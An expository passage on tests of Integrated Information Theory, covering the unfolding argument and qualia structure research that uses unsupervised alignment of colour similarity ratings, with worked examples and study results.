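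Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the data did not support their prediction about synchrony, but argued that the test was inadequate. Only 12 of the electrodes inside the skull were in the early visual areas, compared with several hundred in the prefrontal cortex. The consortium agreed that this might explain the missing synchrony.

Neither outcome would have tested the form of a Φ-structure. Synchrony shows that activity in two areas rises and falls together, but not which groups of neurons have irreducible causes and effects, or how these overlap. Two areas can also be synchronised because a third drives both. The prediction came from IIT's proposal about how the theory applies to the brain, and its proponents could revise that proposal without changing the mathematics.

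Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, objects to the imbalance this creates. If the prediction had succeeded, the experimental plan would have let IIT's proponents claim support for the whole theory, yet its failure counted at most against the proposal about the brain. Chis-Ciure suggests that a success should support only the claims that a failure would have counted against, and that researchers should write down those claims before seeing the results.

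This rule also applies to INTREPID. If the scotoma experiment finds no contraction, IIT's proponents might conclude only that they had put the grid for felt space in the wrong part of the cortex. If they would accept that explanation, finding contraction should count only as support for their choice of location, not for the claim that an experience is identical to a Φ-structure.

### The unfolding argument

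Some critics think that no experiment of this kind could confirm IIT. *The unfolding argument* (2019), by Doerig and colleagues, starts from the fact that a feedforward network can copy the behaviour of a network with loops. To copy a looping network for ten steps, an engineer can build ten layers of units, one for each step, with each layer passing signals to the next. This "unfolds" the loop in time, which is unrelated to unfolding a cause-effect structure. The copy needs many more units but gives the same output for every input.

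The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientists find out about other people's experiences from what they say and do.
2. A feedforward copy of a person's brain would say and do the same things in every experiment.
3. According to IIT, the person is conscious and the copy as a whole is not, because its φs is zero.
4. No experiment based on reports could therefore show that IIT is right about the difference.

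Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science. If researchers trust the copy's reports, the theory is wrong about the copy. If they don't, they give up their only evidence. The argument applies to any theory that makes consciousness depend on how a system is wired rather than what it does.

*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) generalises the problem into a dilemma. Researchers infer experiences from reports, while a theory may predict those experiences from something that can vary while the reports stay the same. In that case, it is always possible to construct a case where the prediction and the inference disagree. But if the predictions can never vary independently of the reports, no experiment can refute the theory.

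IIT's proponents reply that researchers can start by testing the theory on people who can report their experiences, because each person knows that they themselves are conscious and has good reason to think that other people, with similar brains, are too. Grasso and colleagues hold that, if the theory passes these tests, researchers can extend it to infants, animals and machines on the basis of how these are built. On this view, the feedforward copy's words are no better as evidence than a recording of someone saying "I see a blue sky".

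This is a good reply to the charge that nothing could count against IIT. It would be strong evidence against the theory if people lost consciousness when they lost their cerebellum, or if perceived distances across a scotoma reliably stayed the same. Researchers can make these observations without building an unfolded brain. The reply also exposes a gap in the argument's first step, because researchers can trust human reports without having to trust the same words from every possible machine.

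Evidence from human experiments is less effective against a rival theory that fits it as well as IIT does. IIT identifies felt space with the cause-effect structure of a grid of neurons. Suppose a rival identifies it with what the grid allows a person to do, such as judging distances and directing the eyes. In a human brain, damage to the grid changes both. The theories disagree about a copy that keeps the abilities but lacks the structure, and the copy's reports cannot settle the disagreement. A supporter of IIT would have to argue that it explains the human cases better, for example by accounting for why space feels extended.

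## Can similarity judgements reveal the structure of experience?

Most people can say that red looks more like orange than like blue, even though nobody can list the parts of redness. The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues have built a research programme, *qualia structure research*, on such comparisons. They record how similar an experience is to many others, without analysing what it is made of. Hendren and colleagues, who work on IIT, see a practical advantage in this, because comparing two experiences takes far less memory, imagination and vocabulary than describing one.

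### Knowing a thing by its relations

Tsuchiya and his colleagues are motivated by category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the arrows between them. An arrow can stand for almost any directed relation, such as "is part of". According to the *Yoneda lemma*, an object's arrows to and from everything else in its category identify it, except that they cannot separate two objects with exactly the same pattern of arrows. As a rough comparison, someone who knew a railway network could put most of the station names back on an unlabelled map, because few stations have the same connections. By analogy, the redness of red would be fixed by how it relates to every other experience.

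The lemma is proven, but its application to experience is a hypothesis. The lemma concerns all of an object's arrows, whereas an experiment collects only a sample of them, usually as one number per pair of objects. It also applies within a single category, and two people's experiences would form two, so it does not show that experiences in matching positions feel the same.

### From ratings to a match

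Suppose Ana and Ben rate how different three coloured patches look from one another, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 7 (most different). Ana gives red and orange a 2, orange and blue a 5, and red and blue a 7. Ben's ratings for the same pairs are 1, 5 and 6. Each person's ratings form a *distance matrix*, a table with a row and a column for every colour.

The usual way to compare two such tables is to line up Ana's red with Ben's red, because they looked at the same patch. This takes for granted that the patch gives them corresponding experiences, which is the very thing in question. In *unsupervised alignment*, researchers remove the colour names first. Ben's colours become X, Y and Z, with a distance of 1 between X and Y, 5 between Y and Z, and 6 between X and Z. Researchers then look for the pairing that makes the two sets of distances agree best. For each pairing, they subtract Ben's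 distances from Ana's, square the differences and add them up:

| Ana's red | Ana's orange | Ana's blue | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Z | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Y | X | Z | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| Z | Y | X | 9 + 16 + 1 = 26 |
| Z | X | Y | 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 |
| Y | Z | X | 9 + 1 + 36 = 46 |
| X | Z | Y | 16 + 0 + 36 = 52 |

Pairing red with X, orange with Y and blue with Z gives the smallest mismatch. The researchers restore the names only after finding this pairing, and they learn that X was Ben's red.

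Three colours have six possible pairings, but 93 colours have about 10^144. For larger sets, researchers use *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport*, which allows partial matches, so that Ana's red could go 80 percent to X and 20 percent to Y. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, which applies the method to materials instead of colours, gives the quantity to minimise, apart from a term that smooths the search:

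mismatch = sum over all i, j, k and l of (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

D_ij is Ana's distance between colours i and j, D′_kl is Ben's distance between colours k and l, and Γ_ik is how much of Ana's colour i is matched to Ben's colour k. The search can stop at a match that is better than similar matches but not the best overall, so researchers repeat it from many starting points.

Alignment cannot identify a single best pairing when the distances are symmetrical. Suppose Ana and Ben both place red and green 4 apart, and both colours 6 from blue. Pairing Ana's red with Ben's red and her green with his green gives a mismatch of zero, but so does pairing her red with his green and her green with his red. Ben's experiences of the two colours could be the reverse of Ana's, and their ratings would still be identical. If all three distances were equal, all six pairings would fit equally well.

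A fourth colour can break the tie. Suppose both people place orange 2 from red, 5 from green and 6 from blue. Swapping red and green then gives a mismatch of (2 − 5)² + (5 − 2)² = 18, and only the correct pairing gives zero. If Ben's experiences of red and green were the reverse of Ana's, he would rate the orange patch as more like the green patch than the red one, and alignment would reveal the reversal.

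The method cannot detect any symmetry that remains. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* derives a general requirement from such cases. If a theory covers private qualities that people cannot compare with one another, its laws must stay the same when each person's experiences are relabelled in a way that preserves the relations between those experiences.

### What the colour studies found

The largest test so far used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected similarity ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, which a screening test confirmed. Most of the colour-blind group probably had trouble telling red from green.

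No participant rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time. For each pool, they placed the colours as points in a space so that the distances between points fitted the ratings as well as possible. They then aligned two pools without colour names, and repeated this for 20 random pairs of pools:

| Pools compared | Best match is the right colour | Right colour among the best five |
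|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Many neighbours among the 93 colours look almost alike, so a near miss matters little, and 94 percent is a strong result for a search that used only distances. For the next step, *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* says researchers should call two people's structures equivalent only if the whole structures align very well.

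Comparing typical and colour-blind pools shows that unsupervised alignment can reveal differences that a correlation misses. When the researchers matched the colours by name, the distances in one such pair of pools correlated at 0.66, which would normally count as a fair resemblance. When they aligned the pools without the names, the match was close to chance, probably because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.57 and a matching rate of 7.5 percent.

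However, a low matching rate does not measure how different two structures are. In simulations by Kawakita and colleagues, pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7 had matching rates ranging from chance to nearly perfect. A small difference can disrupt the whole match, depending on where it occurs.

Pooling also limits what we can conclude from the high rates. Suppose one in ten people with typical colour vision experienced red and green reversed. Two random pools would contain roughly the same share of such people, so their averages would still align. Kawakita and colleagues make no claim about individuals and estimate that a reliable comparison between two people would need more than 4,000 ratings from each. Togashi and colleagues address the alignment of individuals in a 2026 preprint, which Hendren and colleagues cite.

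Young children need a much shorter task. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes one with nine colours, a touch panel and four answers from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". Japanese children aged 3 to 12 and Chinese children aged 6 to 8 took part. The researchers concluded that children's colour structures resemble those of adults, with small changes as they grow up. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) show that noisier answers from the younger children could explain those changes, because occasional random answers raise the average similarity ratings of very different colours. They also find it unclear what, if anything, such ratings can reveal about qualia.

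Language models make that doubt more pressing. Kawakita and colleagues found in separate work that a model's colour ratings can be aligned with those of people with typical vision, but they do not conclude that the model sees colours. The model's ratings could come from knowledge of how people talk about colours. Human ratings may also reflect some of this knowledge, and the researchers accept that their matrices only approximate the structure of experience.

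The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects that two people could experience every colour differently while the similarities among their colours stayed the same. This is a sound objection to some of the press coverage, but Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures only as necessary for having the same experiences and say explicitly that they are not sufficient.

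### Relations between experiences and within one

IIT's relations bind the red of a letter to its place and shape within one experience, whereas the similarity of red to orange relates that experience to another one the person might have had. Even if a red and an orange patch are on the screen together, their similarity is not a relation in IIT's sense, because two distinctions can be alike in form without sharing any units.

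Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, argue that neither relations between the parts of an experience nor similarities between whole objects are enough by themselves. A description of the parts can specify that a colour fills a shape, but not what the colour is like. Similarity can place a red apple near a red ball, but it does not show how the apple's colour and shape combine into one experience.

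They propose attaching a set of similarity measurements to each part of an experience. For example, the left and right halves of the visual field share the vertical line through the point where the person is looking. Researchers would measure the qualities in each half and in the whole field. If the measurements for the two halves agree along the shared line and fit together into exactly one set of measurements for the whole, they form what mathematicians call a *sheaf*, in which the parts determine the whole. Hendren and colleagues point out that this fit fails for impossible figures, whose parts each make sense but cannot belong to one object.

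This framework is closer to IIT than a single table of colours is, because it includes parts and wholes. But it describes only the experience, and researchers would still have to compare it separately with causes and effects in the brain.

Lee-Youngzie and colleagues also prefer arrows to distances because similarity can depend on direction. Someone might find pink more like red than red is like pink. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* notes that researchers have repeatedly found such asymmetries for colours, faces and objects, yet rarely take them into account. A distance is the same in both directions, so placing colours in a space averages out the asymmetry.

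### What a test of IIT would need

A kernel is IIT's conjectured cause-effect structure for a colour. If each hue has its own kernel, the kernels for red and orange should resemble each other more than either resembles the kernel for blue. Hendren and colleagues propose comparing similarities among kernels with the similarities people report. This would give IIT a falsifiable prediction about colour, but three things are missing.

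IIT 4.0 lacks a measure of distance between Φ-structures. IIT 3.0 used the *earth mover's distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, like moving soil from one set of heaps to another. Hendren and colleagues suggest Gromov–Wasserstein transport as a substitute. Masafumi Oizumi, who helped develop IIT 3.0, also helped bring this method to colour experience. Ordinary Gromov–Wasserstein transport compares only pairs of points, whereas a relation in IIT can join any number of distinctions. Togashi and colleagues are working on a version for hypergraphs, which can include those larger relations.

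Researchers would also need the kernels, which they cannot feasibly unfold from a real brain. *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* (2024) suggests that category theory might make the calculations more manageable. Hendren and colleagues propose using a proxy, an "information structure" estimated from recordings of neural activity. They compare it to the perturbational complexity index, which is a proxy for the quantity of consciousness.

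Such a stand-in could show that the brain's responses to colours are arranged in the same way as the colours people report. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes brain scans in which red, green and yellow each evoked similar activity in different people. But nearly every theory of colour vision predicts that similar colours produce similar activity, so a structure estimated from activity alone cannot test IIT's distinctive claim, which is about connections.

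The last requirement is a rule that links distances between kernels to ratings. Two kernels might be close in the part that corresponds to brightness and far apart in the part for hue. Hendren and colleagues suggest using the ratings to find the pattern within the kernels whose similarities match those among hues. This could be a good way to form a hypothesis, but the match would not be evidence for IIT, because the researchers would have chosen the pattern for its fit. They could avoid this circularity by choosing the pattern with one set of colours and predicting the ratings for another. A harder test would be to use a change in the model's wiring to predict how colour-blind people's ratings differ from those of other people.

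Tastes and smells may offer better tests than colours, since researchers already know roughly how people arrange colours. Hendren and colleagues point out that it is less obvious whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

Φ does not measure variety, which is another gap in IIT that the same tools might help fill. Kusano, Saigo and Tsuchiya have used indices based on similarity ratings to estimate the effective number of different experiences in a set. Three nearly identical reds would count as little more than one experience, and three very different colours as almost three. Hendren and colleagues suggest that applying such an index to a Φ-structure could measure variety alongside quantity.

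### Two structures with the same similarities

Even a perfect match between two people's ratings would leave the inner structure of their colours open. Suppose that each of Ben's colours corresponds to a chain of distinctions, where each distinction overlaps only with its neighbours. For another person, Cleo, each colour corresponds to a closed loop, which has one more relation than a chain of the same length:

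| Colour | Ben's chain | Cleo's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 distinctions, 2 relations | 3 distinctions, 3 relations |
| Orange | 4 distinctions, 3 relations | 4 distinctions, 4 relations |
| Blue | 9 distinctions, 8 relations | 9 distinctions, 9 relations |

The table leaves out self-relations. Suppose also that the distance between two structures is the difference in the number of relations they have, and that people's ratings match this distance exactly. Ben and Cleo would then both rate red and orange as 1 apart, orange and blue as 5 apart, and red and blue as 6 apart. Their matrices would align perfectly, even though no colour has the same structure for both of them. According to IIT, Cleo's red would feel different from Ben's.

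Counting relations is a crude measure, and a better one would distinguish a chain from a loop. But Ben's colours include no loops and Cleo's include no chains, so neither of them could rate that difference.

Kawakita and colleagues' partial answer is to collect more kinds of comparison, including comparisons between the senses. If a certain musical note corresponded to a loop for both people, Cleo might find it more like red than Ben does. Each added comparison rules out some possible inner structures, but no number of them can reveal a difference that leaves every similarity unchanged. This could happen if Cleo's notes differed from Ben's in the same way as her colours do.

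### Are the relations enough?

On a strong reading of qualia structure research, such a leftover difference would not be a difference in experience. Hendren and colleagues connect this reading with *ontic structural realism*, the view that relations are more fundamental than the things they relate. If redness is only a position among all possible experiences, then Ben and Cleo see the same red. Kawakita and colleagues use the method but take no position on whether qualia also have a purely private side.

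IIT's proponents call the use of similarity judgements *extrinsic*, because it describes an experience by its relations to others rather than by what it is in itself. They still consider it useful, especially for qualities that people cannot break down by introspection. In their view, red is more similar to orange than to blue *because* of the inner structures of the three experiences, and a table of similarities records this without explaining it. They add that a purely relational account is open to Newman's objection.

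The two sides are closer than this suggests, because IIT also implies that a specific experience must differ from other possible ones. They disagree about whether these differences make the experience what it is or follow from what it is. Similarity ratings cannot settle this, since both views allow Ben and Cleo to give identical answers. The ratings could still count against an account of kernels that predicted red should look more like blue than like orange.

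IIT's side of the argument also has a weakness, because the theory cannot yet answer the reasonable question of what makes red resemble orange. Hendren and colleagues call the colour kernel a placeholder. Grasso and colleagues compare similarity ratings to the way chemists identify an element by its reactions or the light it emits. Chemists had catalogued many such properties before anyone could explain them by the structure of atoms, and research on colour has likewise so far made more progress in cataloguing similarities than in explaining them.
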